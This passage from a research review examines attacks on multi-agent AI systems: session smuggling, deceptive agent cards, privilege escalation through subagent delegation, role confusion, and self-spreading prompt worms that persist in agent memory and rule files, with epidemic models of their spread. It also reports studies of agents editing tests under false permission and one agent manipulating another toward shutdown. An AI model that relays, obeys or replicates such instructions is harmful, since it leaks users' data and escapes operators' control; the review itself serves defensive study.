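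1. The client agent opens a session with an ordinary request.
2. While the session is open, the remote agent sends further messages that ask for information or call for actions.
3. The remote agent returns the answer that the client wanted.

The client accepts the messages in the second step because they belong to a session it opened with an agent it chose. Rechecking the remote agent's identity at each turn would make no difference.

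Unit 42 tried this with two of its own agents, a financial assistant that served a user and a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the user asked for a briefing on the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. By the end, the financial assistant had disclosed its instructions, a description of its tools and its conversation history with the user. Its log shows the request in row 10 and the answer in row 28, and the 17 rows between them record an exchange the user never asked for.

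In the second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy 10 shares, although the user had asked only for news. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew what tools the financial assistant had. The attacker could have learned this from the first attack or from public information. Unit 42's researchers could watch the exchange between the assistants because they were using a developer interface. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the final news summary.

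Unit 42 ran these demonstrations on a system it had designed, and it reports no success rates. It had not seen the attack in the wild. The open session was only part of the problem, because the attack also depended on the financial assistant being allowed to trade without asking the user and on the model following its peer's instructions. Unit 42 argues that any protocol, not just A2A, would have the same weakness if it let agents hold long conversations and the agents trusted one another by default.

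Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards, among other defences, but acknowledges that they can't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. (Palo Alto Networks also sells products for detecting such attacks, and the report recommends several.)

Unit 42 considers the danger lower when one administrator controls all the agents. That is plausible for smuggling, which needs a malicious agent at the other end, but it would be a mistake to rely on it more generally. Google controlled both agents in its repository, and the attacker didn't need a malicious agent because one of Google's agents was reading the attacker's text.

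### Agents that misdescribe themselves

An attacker who wants to be at the other end of a session must first get the client to choose their agent. A2A clients can choose by reading agent cards, and each agent's publisher writes its card. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant who tests companies' defences, examines what happens when a card is untrue.

The consultant set up four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and one was the rogue. The rogue's card contained a claim that it was good at everything and an instruction to prefer it. A language model acting as the host read the four cards and had to pick an agent to answer the user's question about how many dollars a pound is worth.

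The model picked the rogue agent, although it wrote more than once in its reasoning that the currency agent was the right one for the job. It then gave weight to the rogue's supposed versatility and to the card's statement that the rogue should come first. Because the card contained both a boast and an instruction, the test can't separate their effects.

A rogue agent in this position receives whatever the user sends. It can return an error and keep the data, or it can return a wrong answer. LevelBlue, which sells security services, gives the example of a slightly altered exchange rate, which the user might act on without noticing the change.

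The evidence is thin because LevelBlue reports one question put to one unnamed model, and the dummy agents gave fixed replies instead of doing any work. No real service was involved. The experiment is still useful because it shows a gap that signatures can only partly close. LevelBlue imagines an attacker who breaks into an honest agent's machine and rewrites its card. A signature check could catch the change as long as the publisher keeps its signing key off that machine, but it could not catch a dishonest publisher that signs its own false card.

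### Commands that cross from one protocol to another

In October 2026, news reports described a more general threat, in which a command spreads through a company's agents because each one trusts the last. Antipov (2026) titled one report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP trust relationships"). The reports drew on work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, who makes a more modest claim in his original write-up.

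*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, starts from the fact that companies use several agent protocols side by side, although the designers of each one assumed it would operate alone. An attacker gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to reach something that only another gives access to. The preprint presents three scenarios. In the first, an attacker moves from a tool connected over MCP to an agent reachable over A2A. In the second, the attacker goes the opposite way, using a malicious agent that impersonates a legitimate one to reach tools. In the third, text that enters through one protocol changes what an agent does through another.

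Syed (2026) sets out the steps of such an attack in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a June working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An injected instruction first reaches an agent that uses MCP. The agent calls a tool that connects to an internal service, then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

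The attack succeeds mainly because of the inheritance in the third step. The second agent may have received only a request from a familiar agent, and the only name the outside service receives is the first agent's. According to Antipov, a likely reason nobody intervenes is that a component may check requests from inside the company less strictly than requests from outside.

Syed doesn't report carrying out this chain in a company's live system, and he calls it an area for further analysis. The document's test results come from a scanner he wrote to find flaws in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. He ran it on test servers he had set up for the purpose, and he says he makes no claim about its performance on production systems.

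In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had repaired MCP servers after hearing from Mohiuddin. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five had a form of server-side request forgery, in which the server accepts a web address or part of one from an agent and fetches whatever is there without checking where the address really leads. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact internal machines that outsiders can't reach. The server is a confused deputy because it uses its own access to the internal network on a stranger's behalf.

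Google's flaw shows how a partial check can fail. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, explains that Google's server cleaned up the input it received from users but did not properly control redirects, which send a visitor from one address to another. The flaw has a severity of 8.0 out of 10, and Google's fix includes lists of addresses that the server may and may not contact. Mohiuddin says that at JPMorgan, one tool checked addresses against an approved list while a second tool next to it fetched anything. He rates that flaw as medium severity. Google's public advisory credits him with discovering the Google flaw, but the account of JPMorgan's response is his own.

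Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem is structural, and he sees the five fixes as support because teams with no shared code or owner had made the same mistake. The fixes do support his argument, and they also show that the second step of his chain, in which an agent calls a tool that reaches an internal service, was possible with software that large organizations had published. None of the fixes addresses the third step, in which one agent accepts a task from another because of who sent it, so a company could repair every one of these servers and still have agents that trust each other too much.

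The best evidence for that step from a live system still comes from Google's repository. The two agents there passed on an attacker's instruction without using A2A. One posted a comment on a public web page, and a workflow checked the commenter's name.

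## Why language models follow instructions from other agents

In Google's repository, ordinary software decided whether to act on a comment, whereas in the online shop, software only checks the signature, and a model then decides whether to act on the request. That decision depends partly on where the software places the request in the text the model reads, and partly on how the request sounds.

### Where a peer's message ends up

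A harness is the software that assembles the text a model reads and runs the model's tools. It sorts the text into a few types of message. System messages hold the developer's standing instructions, user messages hold requests, and assistant messages hold the model's own earlier output. Tool results hold what a tool returned, such as a file or a web page. None of these types is reserved for other agents, so whoever builds the harness has to send another agent's message as one of them.

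| Message type | How another agent's text can get there | How models learn to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | An agent calls a peer as it would call a tool, and the answer comes back | As information without authority |
| User message | An orchestrator delegates a task to a subagent | As a request to carry out within the system message's limits |
| System message | An agent writes the standing instructions for a new subagent | As rules that outrank the user's request |

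The same words can therefore gain authority as they move through a system. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction privilege escalation and ranks the levels as tool < user < system. Escalation occurs when a harness later gives a piece of content *c* a higher level, *P*ₕ(*c*), than the level at which it first entered, *P*(*c*). In the shop, the hidden paragraph in the customer's email reaches the support agent as a tool result. The support agent turns it into a refund request, and the payments agent's harness may well present that request as a user message, which would raise the paragraph from tool to user level without anyone deciding that it should.

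He et al. demonstrated the effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. An attacker controlled a code repository containing a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The back door was visible in the source code. When the agent read an instruction in the repository to start the server, it inspected the code, recognized the danger and refused. But the agent followed an instruction to delegate the job to a subagent, which started the server. Both agents used the same model, but the subagent received the request as a user message.

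The change of position may not be the only cause. The main agent inspected the server before refusing, while the subagent said it would run the script directly. The subagent also started with a fresh conversation, so it may not have seen the surrounding text that made the request look suspicious.

The researchers then tried 13 kinds of harm, including stealing data and running commands remotely, on six coding harnesses. All 13 worked on all six when the agents could act without approval. Once the malicious text had reached the user level, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. That average excludes cases where the text was never delegated, so the whole attack may succeed less often. Placing the text in a subagent's system message worked in 80.3% of attempts.

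### Training models to rank their sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models to obey some types of message over others. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the method as a rule for choosing between conflicting instructions, with system messages first, users second and tools last. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an order to forward the user's files, the model should write the summary and ignore the order.

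Later work has tried to make models better at applying the rule. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to reason about which instruction ranks higher before they act. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts in the training data to conflict with the system prompts. The method covered only the system and user levels. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a training dataset for the most capable models. The paper's example of a trick such models face is a text labeled as a system instruction with "priority 1000" and containing a demand that the model reveal a secret PIN.

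*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) reported that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked examples in which two instructions pursue different goals, as opposed to one instruction breaking a constraint set by another. Adding such examples made two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, better at following the instruction hierarchy on realistic tasks not seen in training. The gap matters for agents because an attacker often wants the agent to do a different job, such as making a payment instead of writing a summary.

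The hierarchy has not been a reliable safeguard. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations that found it brittle in proprietary models, though they date from 2024 and 2025. But a peer agent could fool even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly, for two reasons.

One problem with the instruction hierarchy is that it has no level for other agents. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses the order system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool, where "history" means earlier conversation. Messages from a company's own orchestrator and from an unknown firm's agent both have to fit into these levels, alongside everything else. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* identifies this as a general limit of existing methods, which fix a few labels during training.

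The other reason is that the hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a bad request may not conflict with any other instruction. The payments agent's system message tells it to refund customers for broken goods. If a peer asks for such a refund on the attacker's behalf, the agent can follow both instructions and send the attacker the money.

Teaching models never to obey tool results would not solve this either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, the same email is information in one conversation and amounts to an order to share project details in another. An agent usually asks a peer for advice in order to act on the answer.

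### Text that sounds like a user's request

A model may also misjudge where a message came from, even when the harness has labelled it correctly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models identify a speaker more by style than by label. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The training text was identical web text wrapped in different labels, so the probe could learn only how the labels affected that activity.

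They then applied it to a conversation in which every passage had a user label. In gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of only 2%.

The confusion also affected what models did. Six OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding fabricated reasoning that imitated the model's style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In another test, the researchers kept the fabricated argument but reworded it in a different style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

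This could make relayed instructions more persuasive than the originals. An agent that passes on an attacker's demand tends to rewrite it as a clear request for work, much as a user would write it. This is an inference, because Ye and colleagues hid their commands in web pages rather than in messages between agents. If it is correct, labelling a peer's message as a tool result would help less than the table above suggests.

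Their work also makes refusals harder to interpret. They think models often resist injections by recognizing familiar attacks, not by correctly identifying the source. GPT-5.5 may have refused to start the server because the instruction came from a file, or because it looked like an attack. A good score on commands planted in web pages is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle commands delegated by another agent. An injection test covers delegated commands only if some of its attacks arrive through another agent.

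### *The Dark Side of LLMs*

The most widely quotable evidence that models obey their peers is a result of 18 out of 18. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave agents access to a computer's terminal and tried to make them install malware that would hand an attacker control of the machine. They compared three routes:

- **Direct:** the agent received the malicious text as its user's request.
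- **Document:** the agent retrieved a document containing the hidden text while answering an ordinary question.
- **Peer:** one agent retrieved the document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the terminal.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, and several from Mistral and Qwen. The paper's current version reports that every model ran the command at least once when a peer asked. An earlier version reports much lower figures.

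| Route | Vulnerable models, earlier version | Vulnerable models, current version | Successful model–prompt combinations, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

(The earlier version also gives 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6% in one passage. Those percentages fit 13 models, so they are probably left over from a still earlier draft.)

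The list of models changed slightly between versions, but a more important difference is that the researchers tested more attack prompts. The earlier version describes one malicious command and one message urging the agent to run it. The current version combines three commands with two messages to make six prompts, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them worked. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted all three routes in the earlier version and was vulnerable to all three in the current one. Of the six prompts, only one worked directly and only one through a document, while four worked through a peer agent.

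The last column is tallied from the paper's detailed results and counts each prompt separately. By this count, sending the command through a peer was only slightly more effective than sending it directly. Six models ran the command for more prompts when it came from a peer, five for fewer, and seven for the same number. Llama 4 went from no prompts to four and Claude 4 Opus from two to five, while a model based on DeepSeek-R1 went from six to four.

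The effect of going through a peer depended on the message. The first message replaced letters with digits and demanded immediate execution without confirmation, which looks like an attack. The command ran in 33 of 54 combinations when that message was sent directly and in 49 when it came through a peer. The second message used ordinary spelling and told the agent that it had to run the command before it could answer. With that message, the command ran in 47 of 54 combinations directly and in 39 through a peer. If models simply trusted their peers, the command should have run more often through a peer with both messages.

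The first agent may have made the difference by cleaning up the message. In an exchange that Lupinacci and colleagues reproduce, the second agent receives only the bare command, without the strange spelling or the urgency. But the first agent has to agree to pass the command on, so some attempts through the peer route may have failed before the second agent received anything.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply looser rules to them than to people. Their experiment can't establish this, because the second agent's system message told it that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations". A fair comparison would send the same agent the bare command, under equivalent instructions, once from a person and once from another agent.

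One of their follow-up tests is also evidence against the idea that models simply trust other agents. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable, and attached the malicious command to the computer's address. On all three models they tested, the attack still worked through the direct and document routes but failed through a peer, because the second agent took only the address it needed and dropped the rest. When the researchers instead built the tool around a program that can start other programs, the peer route worked on all three models.

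All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't measure how often current models would run such a command. But a much newer model can still refuse a job and then do it after delegation, as GPT-5.5 did when it started a server for He and colleagues.

### Claimed permission and a peer's example

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) found that three newer models were much harder to induce to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each had to repair real faults in software, but one test required behaviour that no correct repair could produce. The agents could pass only by editing the test, which they had been instructed not to do.

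Zhang used four versions of one passage in the user message. One didn't mention other agents. Another said that a peer called Agent-22 had edited the test and that nobody had penalized Agent-22. A third said that Agent-22 had edited the test but that the change had been reverted as a violation. The last falsely claimed that a human principal had authorized the edit.

| What the message added | Runs | Runs in which the agent edited the test |
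|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0 |
| A peer's example, unpunished or punished | 104 | 0 |
| A false claim of permission | 52 | 3 |

These totals combine three set-ups with different instructions and tools. Two told the agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorization, which would help explain the zero, but the third had no such warning and also produced no edits in its 30 runs with a peer's example.

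Claude rejected the false permission in all 20 runs, usually because the claim's source could not override the standing rule. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both with tools that made editing easy. It seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs with those tools, and in one of seven when it had to write a formal patch. Gemini made the third edit and undid it on its next turn.

Three edits are too few to rank the models or estimate a rate. The peer conditions also tested something weaker than obedience, because Agent-22 never gave any instructions. Still, a claim of permission occasionally led to an edit, while a peer's example never did.

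Zhang also put agents in teams of three with a shared message board. Agents usually inspected the code before endorsing a diagnosis that a teammate had posted. Teams of three different models recognized the impossible test in 19 of 21 runs, and teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 14 of 21. Nobody planted a false message on the board, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could defeat this checking.

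### Peers in a live laboratory

Agents with memory, email and days of shared history can influence each other in messier ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty researchers probe and attack a group of such agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the agents, including Ash and Flux, ran on Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands on their own machines and talk to one another on Discord, a chat service.

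In the most serious case involving peers, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways. Ash refused about half the time at first, but always gave in after the researcher reworded the instructions. On one holiday, Ash tried to make Flux shut down by sending it manipulative emails. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which is one way instructions can start to spread.

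The agents Doug and Mira showed how listening to a peer can help. A researcher asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. After they exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request followed a pattern of social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying. But the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have followed it later.

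The same two agents also rejected an email in which a researcher posed as their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They confirmed their decision by messaging that Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true. Each then took the other's agreement as further support. They were right to reject the email, but they would probably have rejected it even if the warning had been true.

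Flux, meanwhile, mistook its own messages in a shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself, even though they carried Flux's user ID. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy.

Some attacks through other agents failed. A researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast disguised instructions to other agents, using encoded text, pictures and fake configuration commands. The agent decoded the hidden text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to send it.

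Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents fail. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents, contrary to the security advice for OpenClaw, the software behind them. The cases show what can happen between agents with broad access and weak boundaries, and a company with stricter settings might see few such failures.

### Trust in peers, or a habit of doing tasks?

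These results may occur because models give other agents special trust, as Lupinacci and colleagues believe, or because models follow any text that reads as a task and appears where tasks normally do, whoever wrote it.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) offers some support for the first explanation. In 1,488 simulated chains of interaction, one agent sought help from another that held sensitive information, and the risk of exposing that information rose with the level of trust between them. Because the experimenters set that level, the result shows that models respond to assigned trust but leaves open how much they trust a peer without being told to.

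Most of the other evidence fits the second explanation better. The subagent that started the server received an ordinary user message, so it could have obeyed without any special regard for agents. He and colleagues also reproduced the escalation without a peer, using scheduled tasks and saved goals, where an agent's own stored text comes back to it as a user message. The second agent in *The Dark Side of LLMs* ran commands that looked like part of its job and dropped the parts that its job didn't require. In Zhang's experiment, news that a peer had edited the test never led an agent to do the same, although under one set of instructions it made Claude more likely to refer the problem to a human (6 of 14 runs, against none of 7 without the news).

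Signs of authority can matter as well as the habit of doing tasks. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, proof of delegated authority made two models more willing to act on a claim. Mira changed course after a warning from Doug, but Doug gave reasons, and a person who gave the same reasons might have had the same effect. None of these studies kept the request and its position the same while changing only whether the sender was a person or an agent, which would be the cleanest way to separate the explanations.

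The difference affects what a developer should fix. If models trusted other agents too much, a line in the system message telling the payments agent to be wary of them might be enough. If models follow tasks instead, that line will do little whenever the harness presents the support agent's request as a user message, because the payments agent may not apply the warning to it.

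## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

In the refund story, the hidden paragraph causes one payment but spreads no further, because the payments agent doesn't pass it on. Suppose the paragraph also contained an instruction to copy it into every order note. The support agent writes it into the note on order 7731. A warehouse agent reads the note to send a replacement and copies the paragraph into a message to an outside courier company's agent, which has never seen the customer's email.

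A compromise spreads when an agent reads an attacker's instruction, acts on it, and produces output that carries the instruction to another agent, which can repeat the cycle. Researchers call an agent that does this "infected" and each transfer between agents a "hop". The attacker plants the first copy and may never learn where the others end up.

As with the refund request, a valid signature identifies only the latest sender, so the courier's agent can't trace the message back to the customer's email. A test in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) shows that the origin can disappear after one hop. A tester asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to another and report back. The agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, with no trace of the tester in it, and the other agent answered with its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact.

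Getting an instruction to spread between agents is harder than getting one agent to obey it, because each agent must also reproduce the instruction well enough for the next agent to follow it. The attacks below spread because agents read text and pass it on, so they need no break-in. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different attack, in which a program containing a language model breaks into computers on a network and installs copies of itself.

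### Where the copies are kept

An instruction can reach the next agent by several routes, and they differ most in how long a copy lasts.

| Route | How the next agent comes to read the instruction | When the copy disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Another agent sends it | When the conversation ends |
| Shared file | A user or task requires the agent to open the file | When someone deletes or cleans the file |
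| Long-term memory | The harness loads the agent's own saved notes | When someone edits the notes |
| Retrieved document | A search for relevant text returns it | When someone removes it from the search index |

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. The harness starts each session with an empty conversation and then loads saved files, such as the agent's standing rules and its notes from previous work. An instruction that arrived in a message is normally gone when the session ends. But if the agent saves it in one of those files, the harness loads it in every later session, and the agent reads it as its own notes or rules. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the instruction, because the new session loads the same files.

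In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe how an agent writes tainted text to a file, an agent later reads the file, and the reader then takes a risky action. They argue that reading deserves at least as much attention as writing, because the text does no harm until it reaches a model that can act on it. Security engineers usually worry most about who can write to a file.

### When spread grows and when it dies out

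Suppose an infected agent's output reaches *k* other agents, and each of them becomes infected with probability *q*. On average, each case then produces this many new ones:

R = *kq*

With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.3, R is 1.2. On average, the tenth hop produces about 6 new cases and brings the total to about 32 infected agents. With *q* = 0.2, R is 0.8, and an average of 5 agents are infected in total, including the first. A defender can therefore stop sustained growth without agents that resist every time. Here, lowering the success rate from 30% to 20% is enough.

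R is an average, so a value above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak. With *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.3, the first agent infects no others 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the whole chain eventually dies out about 60% of the time, though the attacker can then plant another copy.

The formula can mislead, for example by overestimating spread when one agent receives repeated messages. If each message has a 10% chance of infecting its reader, ten messages to ten agents produce one new case on average, while ten messages to the same agent have a 65% chance of infecting it and can't produce more than one case. Clustering has a similar effect, because agents in a team mostly write to one another and soon run out of uninfected teammates. An instruction can therefore spread quickly through a team and still take a long time to reach agents outside it.

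Wording that works on one agent will probably work on others built on the same model, so their infections are not independent. Suppose half the agents in a company run on a model with *q* = 0.4 and the other half are immune. The average *q* is 0.2, which gives R = 0.8 if each agent reaches four others. But if the vulnerable agents write only to one another, R among them is 1.6.

Stored copies make *k* larger. An agent that reaches four new readers in each session and keeps the instruction for five sessions reaches 20 readers, so R is 4 even at *q* = 0.2.

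#### Adding recovery

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out what happens when agents can also lose the infection. In each round of their model, agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers. Only the questioner can infect its partner. If *c* is the share of agents carrying the infection, β is the chance that a carrier infects an uninfected partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, then:

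d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term counts new infections, which a pair can produce only if the questioner is a carrier (probability *c*) and the answerer is not (probability 1 − *c*). The 2 appears because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts recoveries.

Early in an outbreak, a carrier infects about β/2 agents per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). If β ≤ 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, it settles at 75%, even though individual agents keep recovering and getting reinfected.

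The time a compromise takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

### Early demonstrations

Gu and colleagues tested their equation on simulated agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images. They altered an image so that agents would tend to retrieve it from memory and produce harmful text when they saw it. The agent asking a question showed the image to its partner, which saved a copy. The image spread from one agent to nearly all of a million in 27 to 31 rounds. The set-up favoured the attacker because every agent used the model that the image had been tuned for, met others at random and stored the image unchanged.

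Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a text version in 2024 with a worm called Morris II. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarizes how it works. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt that replicates itself. An AI email assistant later retrieves that email while doing other work, leaks data and forwards the prompt to the next assistant. The prompt spreads through retrieved documents, so the attack depends on the assistant's search returning the attacker's email.

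In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that pass work along a chain. Their prompt told each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its tools, add any data it found to a shared note, and copy the prompt into its output. In one attack, an agent that read documents infected an agent with database access, and that agent passed its data to another that could send it out. When agents could see only part of the message history, a prompt without the copying instruction rarely got past the second agent.

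Overall, the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the prompt, but it copied the prompt more accurately and carried out the attack more reliably once infected.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns where agents talked in random pairs. The infectious prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. But it spread to everyone only when it made agents rate it as an important memory. Otherwise, agents stopped recalling it and the number of infected agents fell to zero.

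### Copies that survive a restart

These systems were much simpler than the personal agents people now run. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private test network. OpenClaw, also used in *Agents of Chaos*, has more than 40,000 active installations. It loads an agent's rules from ordinary text files at the start of each session, and by default the agent can edit those files.

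In trials by Zhang and colleagues, an infected agent tried to get a second agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own rules. The infected agent could share a link to a web page, recommend a skill (an add-on package from a public marketplace), or send the instructions directly. It had up to three attempts of eight turns each. A trial counted as successful only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried out a harmful command after a restart, and then passed the instructions on in reply to a harmless prompt.

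The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The success rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three.

| Route | Successful trials, all five models | Average chain length, up to 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
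| Skill package | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

The chain lengths appear to come from MiniMax-M2.5 alone, the most compliant model, so other models would probably produce shorter chains. Links and skill packages deliver the same text at every hop, but agents reword a message as they pass it on, so a coordinator's order could end up as a suggestion from a peer. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the instructions in their files after five restarts.

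Some agents passed on the instructions without obeying the harmful part. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instructions in 65% of trials and passed them on in 55%, but carried out the harmful command in 48%. A company that watches only for harmful commands could miss agents that spread the instructions without carrying them out.

Zhang and colleagues then projected what would happen among 40,000 agents. If each agent met five others per cycle and people cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95–97% would be infected in the long run. Cleaning up half of them per cycle would reduce this to 37–58%. These figures depend heavily on the contact rate, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They also assumed that every agent runs on the same model and has the same number of contacts.

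Real channels would probably slow the spread, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because they carry other messages that distract agents and include people who might notice a strange request. The test channel carried little besides the attack. But other software shares OpenClaw's weakness. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, which comes from a different organization and scans skills before installing them.

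Zha and Wang looked for the same weakness in three agent frameworks. They withheld the frameworks' names so that the developers could fix the weakness first. Their software traced how saved files reached the model and found 31 files or other stores that could carry an attack. Of these, 26 entered the conversation as part of a user message and 5 as part of the system message. Agents obeyed the attacker's text more often when it was in a user message, which fits the idea that models follow whatever looks like a task.

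The frameworks wake their agents on a schedule to check for unfinished work. An infected agent therefore read its saved instructions and wrote to other agents without anyone prompting it. Zha and Wang produced three-hop chains of infection in each framework, and another chain that crossed between frameworks. Turning off messages stopped the spread, though the first agent remained infected. When file writing was turned off instead, the instructions still spread but didn't last.

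This study shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it works. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without giving the number of trials, and they describe the difference between user and system messages only as "high" versus "lower".

### Spread without any contact between agents

A compromise can spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person has a private assistant, and the assistants can't contact one another, but the people routinely share reports, code and other files at work. An assistant reads an infected file, saves the attacker's goal in its memory, and later writes that goal into an unrelated file that its user asked for. A colleague then gives that file to another assistant.

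The researchers wrote 36 test workplaces and social groups with 3 to 12 assistants each. They put the attack in one file and ran each simulation twice for each of four models.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
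| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

(The first hop is from the attacker's file to an assistant, so a second hop is the first time one assistant infects another.)

An assistant that read an infected file adopted the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. The main limit on the spread was that uninfected assistants came across such a file in only 18–55% of their readings. Infected assistants often wrote files that didn't contain the full instruction.

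In three larger simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. One file in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro run stayed infectious for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could open the file again.

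The main attack relied on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants uploaded each new file to the server, which inserted a clean copy of the instruction and sent the file back. The researchers argue that the assistant still does the replicating, because it has to remember the goal, write it into the draft and choose to upload the file. That is fair, but the server repairs the damage from rewording at each hop. If a company blocked uploads to unknown addresses, the attacker would be left with a version that gets weaker as it spreads.

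The attack was also expensive to develop. The researchers used another AI agent to improve the wording separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped after 571 jobs on Grok 4.6 because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of attempts reached a second hop. They think the attack might have succeeded with a larger budget, as it did with Luna, so the result doesn't show that Grok is immune.

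### Can ideas spread through messages alone?

The attacks described so far give agents a procedure to copy. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could spread a belief or goal by persuading other agents in ordinary conversation. They had another model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly rewrite the first agent's instructions, and kept the versions that spread best.

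In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One was infected from the start and could only send direct messages. At the end, an agent counted as infected if its own memory file clearly argued for the idea.

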